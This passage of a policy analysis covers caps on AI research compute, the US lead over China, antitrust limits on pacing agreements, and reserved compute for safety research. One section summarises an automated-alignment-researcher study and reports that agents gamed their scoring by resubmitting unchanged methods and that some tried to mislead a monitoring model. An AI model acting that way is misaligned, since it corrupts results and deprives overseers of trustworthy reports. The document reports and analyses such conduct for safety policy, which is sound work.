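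Those gains themselves depend partly on compute. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the rate at which OpenAI's models got better at predicting text was much higher in 2026 than before. The company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. A cap would therefore slow the improvements that make it less effective over time.

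Suppose a cap cuts R&D compute to 30 per cent of its former level and stays there. The remaining chips can do as much as the old fleet once efficiency has risen 3.3-fold:

months until the old output returns = doubling time × log₂(1/0.3) ≈ 1.74 × doubling time

The doubling time is how long efficiency takes to double under the cap, and it depends on how much the cap slows research. The table starts from Forethought's estimate of six months and Epoch AI's estimate of eight months for training efficiency, with 14 months at the slow end. The three-month row shows what would happen if automation had already doubled the pace Forethought estimated.

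| Doubling time before the cap | Months, if research keeps its old pace | If research slows to half | If research slows to 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| 6 months | 10 | 21 | 35 |
| 8 months | 14 | 28 | 46 |
| 14 months | 24 | 49 | 81 |

Research might keep its old pace if a capped developer could copy every new method from rivals without a cap. It would slow to 30 per cent of that pace in a simple model where agents do all the research and the cap covers both them and their experiments. Half the old pace is closer to the present situation, because people still direct most of the work. By Forethought's figure, research under a fixed cap would then stay below its old level for about 21 months. These estimates assume that efficiency improves at a steady rate. If each gain makes the next one easier, research will return to its old output sooner.

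The opposite could happen if the cap confined developers to small runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 1.5-fold yearly gain for pre-training at small scale. At that rate, output would take about three years to return to its old level.

Even then the developer would be behind where it would have been without a cap. But to hold the developer's research output constant, a regulator would have to lower the cap as efficiency rose. If efficiency doubled every twelve months under the cap, the developer with a million H100-equivalents and a research allowance of 180,000 would have to be cut to 90,000 after one year and 45,000 after two. Lowering the cap this much would make small violations more valuable. After two years, a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest that MIRI's researchers thought intelligence services could probably find, would add more than a fifth to the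 developer's research compute.

A better design adjusts the limit to the capabilities that developers reach, as the AI Futures Project proposed in August. The regulator would only need to notice when models were advancing faster than planned, rather than predict how fast algorithms would improve. OpenAI's suggested limit on perplexity goes further, because a developer would reach it at the same point whether it used more chips or better methods. But a developer waiting at that limit could still find ways to build equally capable models with less compute, and those methods would help it advance quickly once the limit rose.

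### Why a short pause may gain nothing

Calero's objection to short pauses is based on this overhang and on the idea of a critical window, the range of capabilities in which preparation is most useful. For work on misalignment, models in this range would be close enough to the dangerous abilities for researchers to study them, and good enough to help with the research, but not yet dangerous themselves. Calero thinks a slowdown should lengthen the time spent in this window, and that a pause that ends before the window opens only delays it.

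A pause could even shorten the critical window, as a simple example shows. Suppose models score 100 points on a capability scale and gain one point a month, and the window runs from 112 to 118. Governments then ban new training runs for six months. During the ban, better algorithms and chips still raise the score of the best model developers could build by 0.8 points a month. After the ban, that score again rises by one point a month, and actual models gain 1.5 points a month until they catch up to it.

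| Policy | Window opens (month) | Window closes (month) | Time inside (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| Six-month pause, no rebound | 18 | 24 | 6 |
| Six-month pause with rebound | 14 | 19.2 | 5.2 |
| Half speed from the start | 24 | 36 | 12 |
| Half speed inside the window only | 12 | 24 | 12 |

If progress rebounds after the pause, the window arrives two months later but is almost a month shorter. Halving the pace of progress doubles the time spent inside the window, whether the slowdown begins at once or only when the window is reached. The later slowdown leaves a smaller overhang, which is the gap between potential and actual models. If potential kept rising by 0.8 points a month under a limit, the gap would be 3.6 points when the later slowdown ended, compared with 10.8 points if the slowdown had begun at once.

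A late slowdown looks best in the example, but governments can't count on recognising the right time to start one. Calero recommends a limit that starts earlier, lasts until preparation stops producing useful results, and tightens or loosens as evidence arrives. Unlike a complete freeze, letting models improve slowly also gives researchers new systems to learn from. His curves are illustrations rather than measurements, so the size of any real rebound is uncertain.

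The rebound would probably be smaller after a cap on R&D compute than after a pause on large training runs. A training pause leaves developers free to spend their chips on experiments, whereas an R&D cap also slows the search for better algorithms. Calero acknowledges that a training pause would prevent some discoveries too, because researchers can make them only at scale. For instance, OpenAI could not have taught a model as small as GPT-2 to reason, however many experiments it had run.

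An R&D cap does less to prevent an overhang of chips. When a government lifts a 20 per cent share cap from a developer that would otherwise use 66 per cent, research compute can rise 3.3-fold, however long the cap has lasted. An absolute cap creates a larger overhang as the developer's fleet grows. If the fleet grew from one million to nine million H100-equivalents over two years while the research allowance stayed at 200,000, lifting the cap would let research compute rise about thirtyfold, to 66 per cent of the fleet. Raising the allowance in steps would make the increase more gradual. If the allowance doubled every three months, the developer would need about 15 months to reach that share.

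The AI Futures Project calls unused research capacity of this kind "dry tinder". It worries about this most under international agreements, which could last for years and then collapse. For that case, *AI 2040* proposes mutually assured compute destruction. The project considers this mechanism less important for a domestic limit because such a limit would be fairly short anyway.

A large overhang also makes a limit harder to enforce. The permitted level of capability takes fewer resources to reach, so more companies and countries can exceed it. The reward for cheating also grows, because whoever breaks the limit can make a bigger jump in capability.

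A lasting, gradual limit lets developers use some of their new methods as they go, so less unused potential builds up than during a complete pause. Calero argues that over about five years, weaker demand for compute would also slow hardware progress, because chip makers learn by producing chips and benefit from large volumes. A usage cap might not have this effect if customers bought the capacity that researchers gave up. Calero isn't confident about how the industry would respond.

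He still thinks a full pause could make sense in some cases. Harm might arrive suddenly at some level of capability, with no useful warning signs, or preparation might take so long that slower progress wouldn't give researchers enough time. Staying inside the window is also risky, because the longer a developer keeps a powerful model, the more chances thieves have to steal it.

### The lead over China

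An American cap would not bind Chinese developers. In December 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that they were six to seven months behind the American frontier, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. The published gap may be too small, since it depends on release dates and American companies often keep their best models internal for months. ChinaTalk's author would add about two months to allow for this.

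"Drafting" is the analysis's term for following the leader, after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. The best-known method is distillation from American models. Chinese companies can also adopt techniques that American laboratories have already shown to work, or wait a few months and buy the same training data at a much lower price. Some gains may come from espionage.

The estimate of 13 to 14 months builds on work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. The institute calculated from past gains in capabilities with compute that this advantage should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes about half of that gap. The evidence on distillation is scarce and comes partly from experiments with DeepSeek's R1 model.

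The same figures allow a rough estimate of how much a cap would shorten the American lead. If the lead depends on the logarithm of the compute advantage, a sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, each worth about 3.25 months. Cutting American research compute to 30 per cent would eventually remove about 5.6 of the 13 months, leaving about 7.4. If Chinese developers still recovered half of that remainder by drafting, the American lead would be almost four months. If they still recovered a full 6.5 months, it would be less than one month. The first result seems more likely, because a follower has less to copy as it gets closer, but nobody has tested either assumption. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or automated research would use up part of the American lead but not all of it.

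The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by four to eight months. It estimates that China would need longer, about a year, to catch up after an American halt, because Chinese companies would have no new American models to distil or algorithms to copy. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts the gap at three to six months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks that gap could almost double without distillation. Khan has also written for the Institute for Progress, so his estimate may not be independent of ChinaTalk's.

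Recent American measures could leave more time for a cap by slowing Chinese developers. A rule of 16 November requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented clusters abroad make up a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models. Each 10 per cent of this rented compute that the rule stops would delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The delay in capability could be shorter, since Chinese developers can still copy or steal advances. Both delays depend on enforcement, which ChinaTalk considers uncertain.

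Chip controls and defences against distillation are showing early signs of an effect. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Tencent's president expects slower training of its Hunyuan models, although middlemen might find chips to rent in Japan or Kazakhstan. Anthropic says new defences have cut the data that distillers collect from its models by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months.

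Opponents of slowing down think losing even a little of the US lead is too much. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, who put the lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts". Their argument is strongest if a software intelligence explosion is possible, because research would then speed up so much that a lead of a few months could become a very large difference in capability. A cap would give up those months just before they mattered most. But the United States would also have the least time to make its own models safe in that scenario.

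Even supporters of pacing accept a limit on how much to slow down. Amodei has written that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, and want to extend the lead first.

Qian objects that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. She also doubts several supposed Chinese advantages. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips and memory China lacks. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. These points are a good answer to the fear that China has some hidden strength, but they don't show that a lead of six or seven months is enough for a year-long cap.

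A cap could include a condition for loosening it, such as evidence that Chinese models had come within three months of American ones. The AI Futures Project similarly says that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. It also argues that a slowdown might increase America's final lead if companies used the time to improve their security, because China could currently steal the most advanced models soon after American companies built them.

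Delaying model releases would also help. ChinaTalk estimates that if American companies held back each model for another six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from. Such a delay conflicts with a nine-month deployment lag, which rewards developers for releasing models early.

### When companies agree to slow down

American developers also compete with each other, so each would find it easier to slow down if the others did. But an agreement to slow down together might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight, a law firm, explains that courts treat some agreements as illegal in themselves, including those that fix prices or simply restrict output. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

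A court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, and a safety motive would be unlikely to justify it if its only purpose were to slow production. The firm contrasts this with companies that invest jointly in safety research but each set their own timetable. A shared cap on research compute looks more like a pacing agreement, because its purpose is to make products improve more slowly.

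Specialists disagree about how antitrust law would treat an agreement to slow AI development. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies hurt their case by talking about a slowdown instead of common safety procedures. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output, and that the law protects restraints needed for a legitimate collaboration. The article also cites a European case in which carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. A compute cap would have a safety purpose that the carmakers' agreement lacked, but it would also stop companies from competing to make better products.

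Federal officials have mostly been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few large companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. Smaller developers would have some reason to worry about a common percentage cap, since it would tend to preserve the ranking of developers by size.

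Other officials say that existing law already allows cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited laboratories to bring their concerns to him and mentioned a 2014 policy statement on sharing information about cyber threats. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement deals with technical data and doesn't necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development, capabilities or release dates. Officials also withdrew the government's general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

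OpenAI says it needs no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, the talks seem to be about cooperating on safety, not slowing down together. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption for a slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). A much narrower proposal by Senators Banks and Schiff would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data, but as Asianet Newsable describes it, the proposal doesn't cover limits on compute.

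thezvi, in *AI #188*, interprets the voluntary accord that the White House and leading companies signed in September as permission for the companies to meet and agree on safety standards. That may reduce the risk of federal prosecution, but Holland & Knight also warns of private lawsuits.

A cap imposed by Congress would avoid most of this difficulty, since each company would be obeying the government and would need no agreement with its rivals. The government could also collect the compute figures itself, so that competitors never exchanged them. A company acting alone also faces little legal risk because Section 1 applies only to agreements, so Anthropic could adopt its 14-day wait without asking anyone. A promise to slow down only if rivals do the same is riskier, because a court might treat it as an offer that the rivals had accepted.

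## Compute for safety research under a cap

A cap on research compute also affects safety researchers. Alignment research, which aims to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, uses the same chips and agents as capabilities research. Supporters of pacing want to give safety researchers more time, but if a cap doubles their time and halves their chips, they finish no more experiments than before. The problem gets worse as agents take over research, because agents, unlike people, cannot think without chips.

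### Twice the time on half the chips

Suppose a laboratory uses 60 units of compute a year for capabilities research and 5 for safety research, and its models become dangerous after 120 more units of capabilities work.

| Policy | Capabilities (units a year) | Safety (units a year) | Years until danger | Safety work done by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 60 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Both halved | 30 | 2.5 | 4 | 10 |
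| Capabilities halved, safety exempt | 30 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Capabilities halved, 25 units reserved for safety | 30 | 25 | 4 | 100 |

The last column follows from the ratio between the two kinds of research:

safety work = 120 × safety units a year ÷ capabilities units a year

The objection holds for a cap that cuts safety and capabilities research by the same proportion, because the ratio between them doesn't change. Exempting safety research from the cap doubles the safety work done in time, and reserving 25 units of compute a year for it multiplies that work by ten.

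A reservation can also slow capabilities research without a separate cap. If the laboratory has only 65 units a year and must use 25 for safety, it has 40 left for capabilities. It then reaches dangerous capabilities after three years instead of two, having done 75 units of safety work. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could slow down by about one year before China caught up. The two extra years in the table would probably require an international agreement.

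The example assumes that compute is the only input to safety research and that every unit is equally useful. If the pace of safety progress instead rises with the square root of compute, because parallel projects duplicate each other or people need time to digest the results, the four policies produce 4.5, 6.3, 8.9 and 20 units of progress. The reservation then helps less, but even halving both kinds of research now increases safety progress by about 40 per cent. The objection therefore holds fully only if extra time doesn't help safety research without extra chips.

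Another assumption is that safety insights do not depend on newer models. If only work done in the last quarter of the way to the danger point counts, because earlier models are too weak to show the dangerous behaviour, the totals drop to 2.5, 2.5, 5 and 25 units. The policies keep the same order, but most of the compute reserved in the early years is of no use, so a regulator would want the reservation to grow as models approached the danger point.

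Safety work can also bring the danger point closer by making models more capable. The AI Futures Project's August forecast uses a spillover rate of one unit of capabilities research for every five units of safety research. At that rate, the 25 reserved units act like 5 extra units of capabilities research, and the laboratory finishes 86 units of safety work instead of 100. The example also leaves out better algorithms and rivals that reach the danger point first.

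### What safety research uses now

Anthropic has published the only recent figure for a leading developer. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work, including alignment, interpretability and evaluations, took 6 per cent of its AI R&D compute, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Within research that AI agents directed, safety's share was 12 per cent. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company counted compute as capabilities work when it served safety and capabilities equally, which makes the safety figures conservative. The figures cover one week at one company, which measured them itself. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated on pacing.

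Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a small share of compute doesn't prove neglect. Safety staff numbers are low too. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports an estimate that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together had 373 people working full time on safety, out of more than 11,000 employees. The business-intelligence firm Glass.ai compiled the estimate from LinkedIn profiles and other public sources. The first three companies called it too low but offered no alternative figures.

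The gap between 6 and 12 per cent matters for the choice of limit. If agents directed a fifth of Anthropic's R&D compute and a rule halved that part alone, safety research would lose 20 per cent of its compute and capabilities research about 9 per cent. A limit aimed only at research agents could therefore cut safety research by about twice the proportion that it cut capabilities research, unless it exempted safety work.

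### Automated alignment researchers

The best public evidence of what agents can do for safety comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Chen, Wen and Kirchner built automated alignment researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce, one at a time.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons the truth to agree with the user |
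| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request disguised by a trick prompt |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions planted in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something under pressure that it knows is false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
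| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information when it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and submitted its code to a monitoring model. If the monitor approved, the agent trained a small open model on one H200 chip for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result and posted it for all five agents to see. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use any test data. A method failed if it clearly damaged the small model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

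The score on each test was the share of the safety gap that the method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of their scores. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two tests but only 10 per cent on a third would score 40 per cent, so the agents had to improve on every test to score well. The researchers then tried the best methods on a test the agents had never seen, on larger models, and in Petri, an automated audit designed to provoke misbehaviour over several turns of conversation.

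Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. The agents' best method beat the untrained model on the unseen test for all ten failures. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people tackled. This comparison is less informative than it looks because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, compared with 20 per cent for the human proposals, but the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues suggest that people build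 the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine the most promising ones.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It closed 65 per cent of the gap, while Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72 per cent. Sonnet 5 scored two points below Opus 4.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is less than two months of progress at the recent pace. The trial suggests that a short deployment lag would still leave safety researchers with useful agents, but it provides little evidence about a nine-month lag. The early version had also already received some alignment training, and the trial measured only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

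### When chips would hold safety research back

These experiments needed very little compute. Training the study's 1,601 methods for 30 minutes each took about 800 chip-hours, which a million such chips could supply in three seconds. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost less than $1,000. The scoring took more compute, but no cap under discussion would have stopped the study. In an earlier Anthropic demonstration, nine agents spent a combined 800 hours on a safety research problem, for about $18,000. They recovered 97 per cent of a performance gap, while two people working for a week recovered 23 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

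Harder problems could need far more compute. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only when agents work for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. Suppose each trial occupied 1,000 chips for three days. Running 1,601 such trials would take about 115 million chip-hours, or 96 days on 50,000 chips and 19 days on 250,000. A cap that reserved no compute for safety research would seriously harm work of this kind. Chen and colleagues also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. Even a constant share of compute might therefore let safety fall behind.

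Problems that have no test need more than compute, because agents have nothing to optimise. The researchers studied only failures that can already be measured, and did not check whether the improvements survived extensive further reinforcement learning. The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, but the title of the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits that qualification.

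*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a danger that applies even if the agents are honest. Much alignment research involves vague questions whose answers are hard to check. Agents could produce a convincing case that the next model is safe, but with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The developer would then be confident in an unsafe model. More chips might only produce more of this flawed work. People need time to examine the reasoning, design independent tests and argue about the results. A slowdown gives them that time even if the safety budget stays the same.

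A monitor also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation. A few agents tried to mislead the reviewing model. None of the cheating produced a method that the researchers reported as a success, but these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a more capable agent might try harder.

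### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

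The promise covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so even if OpenAI had kept it, the share would soon have become small. OpenAI's computing used about 9.5 times as much power at the end of 2025 as at the end of 2023, so a fifth of the earlier compute would have been about 2 per cent of the later total. The promise also set no amount for any given year and gave no outsider the right to check compliance. A useful earmark would therefore apply to current compute, cover a fixed reporting period, and give an auditor access to the records.

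### A floor that starts low

Under the AI Futures Project's August proposal, the government would first require each company to devote about 5 per cent of its compute to safety, a share low enough that little would go wrong if the company used that entire share for capabilities. Regulators would adjust the rules until the compute produced safety progress without too much capabilities progress, and then raise the minimum to perhaps 25 per cent. The project wants companies and the government to start trials of a 5 to 20 per cent minimum now, partly because the details need testing.

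These percentages are shares of all of a company's compute, while Anthropic's 6 per cent is a share of R&D compute alone. If R&D takes about two thirds of Anthropic's compute, as its share filing suggests, safety has about 4 per cent of the total. The first floor would raise that by a quarter, and the second would multiply it about sixfold. Anthropic could probably absorb the first increase easily. The second would require many more safety researchers, or agents that people trusted to work with little supervision.

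The Institute for Progress (IFP) would wait longer to move resources. It proposes that the government set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research and, once a developer crosses one, encourage it to shift chips and staff to safety research, society's defences, or wider use of existing AI. This would avoid spending heavily on safety research while models are too weak for researchers to learn much from them, but safety teams might not be ready to use a sudden increase. A small permanent minimum of compute for safety research would help them prepare.

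An earmark could also fill a gap in the project's preferred system of limits based on risk assessments. The project acknowledges that such limits reward companies for keeping risk low over the coming months but may not reward long-term alignment research.

### Publishing the results

To enforce the floor, auditors would mainly check that the developer publishes its work. By default, the developer would have to release the code and results of every job run on the reserved compute. If it used this compute to find a better training method, its rivals would get the method too, so it would gain no lead over them. The auditors would see the full records and make sure the developer published any capabilities progress, but they would not have to decide whether each project was really about safety.

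The rule weakens the motive for cheating but doesn't remove it. The company has to use the reserved chips for published work anyway, so capabilities research on them requires no extra compute. A method that halves the cost of running models would still save the company money after every rival had copied it, and the company could benefit even more by using it before publication. A regulator could reduce that advantage by barring the company from using a result in its own models until the result was public.

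Publication also spreads any capabilities progress to the whole industry. If three equal companies each reserved 25 units and learned different things from their safety work, each could gain 15 units' worth of capabilities research a year instead of 5. In the earlier example, this would reduce the safety work each company finishes before the danger point from 86 units to 67, which is still nearly seven times as much as without a cap. Chinese developers could read the same papers, which is one reason the AI Futures Project would require publication only of safety research under a domestic limit, and of all AI research under an international agreement.

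### Work that serves both purposes

A large part of safety research also helps capabilities. The agents in Anthropic's study read papers, proposed training methods and tried to raise test scores. Much the same system would do capabilities research if the safety tests were replaced with mathematics tests. Anthropic has released the system's code.

Whether a cap harms safety research could depend on how it treats mixed work. Under the ceiling Dean and Larsen propose, mixed work has to compete for a capabilities allowance that falls, in their example, from 66 to 20 per cent of compute. This could cut some of the most valuable safety research by 70 per cent.

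With a separate floor, mixed work could count towards the floor instead of the ceiling if the developer published it and auditors found that it contributed substantially to safety. The developer could still use this exception to do some extra capabilities research, which is a good reason to start at 5 per cent.

### Secrets and production models

Some safety results are dangerous to publish. A study of jailbreaks may include new ways to make a model help with a crime, and details of how a company monitors its agents could help an agent avoid the monitors. The AI Futures Project would allow exceptions approved in advance, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture, and researchers could ask the auditors for permission to withhold more. Exceptions for dangerous methods make sense as long as the auditors can read the original. But each exception gives the company a way to hide capabilities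 research, so auditors should require a public description of the project even when they let the company withhold the method.

Requiring publication could also make the research less relevant, because a company that must release its code may keep safety researchers away from its production models and use weaker ones for the reserved work. Small models can still be useful. The main experiments in Anthropic's study used open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the agents also reduced all ten failures together in open models with 32 and 72 billion. But work on open models cannot reveal failures that appear only in a company's newest system. In the Sonnet 5 trial, Anthropic published the results of work on an early version of Opus 4.8 without publishing its own training code. A floor could accept this compromise if auditors confirmed the results inside the company.

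### Filling the quota

A company could also meet the floor with work that produces no new knowledge. It could use many chips repeating the same evaluation thousands of times, and its agents could produce any number of methods and papers. The most common kind of cheating in Anthropic's study was rerunning an unchanged method, which shows how easily agents can use compute without learning anything. Larger training sets did not improve the agents' scores either, so chip-hours are a poor measure of useful safety work.

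Developers could also meet the floor with routine security work. Anthropic screens every action before its research agents carry it out, and the monitors reviewed more than a billion decisions in August 2026, as Soni reports. They blocked about one in 47,000. This monitoring is valuable, but a company with more agents needs more of it. If it counted towards the floor, a developer could meet its safety obligation by expanding its automated capabilities research. Only safety research should therefore count, and regulators should require monitoring separately.

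Publishing descriptions of randomly chosen projects, as Dean and Larsen propose for their disclosures, would let outside researchers spot obvious waste. Regulators could also give companies credit for progress on safety tests that an independent group keeps secret, though this would favour work on failures that researchers can measure over work on the vaguer problems that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

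The AI Futures Project would also let companies donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits, which have less reason to waste it or use it to improve the donor's next model. The donation should be in chip-hours, because a company that donated credits for its own models at retail prices could meet the floor with much less compute than it claimed. Nonprofits may lack the staff to use tens of thousands of chips, and they cannot study a production model unless the company gives them access to it. Donation would work best for research on open models, while research on a company's newest model would have to stay inside the company, monitored by the auditors.
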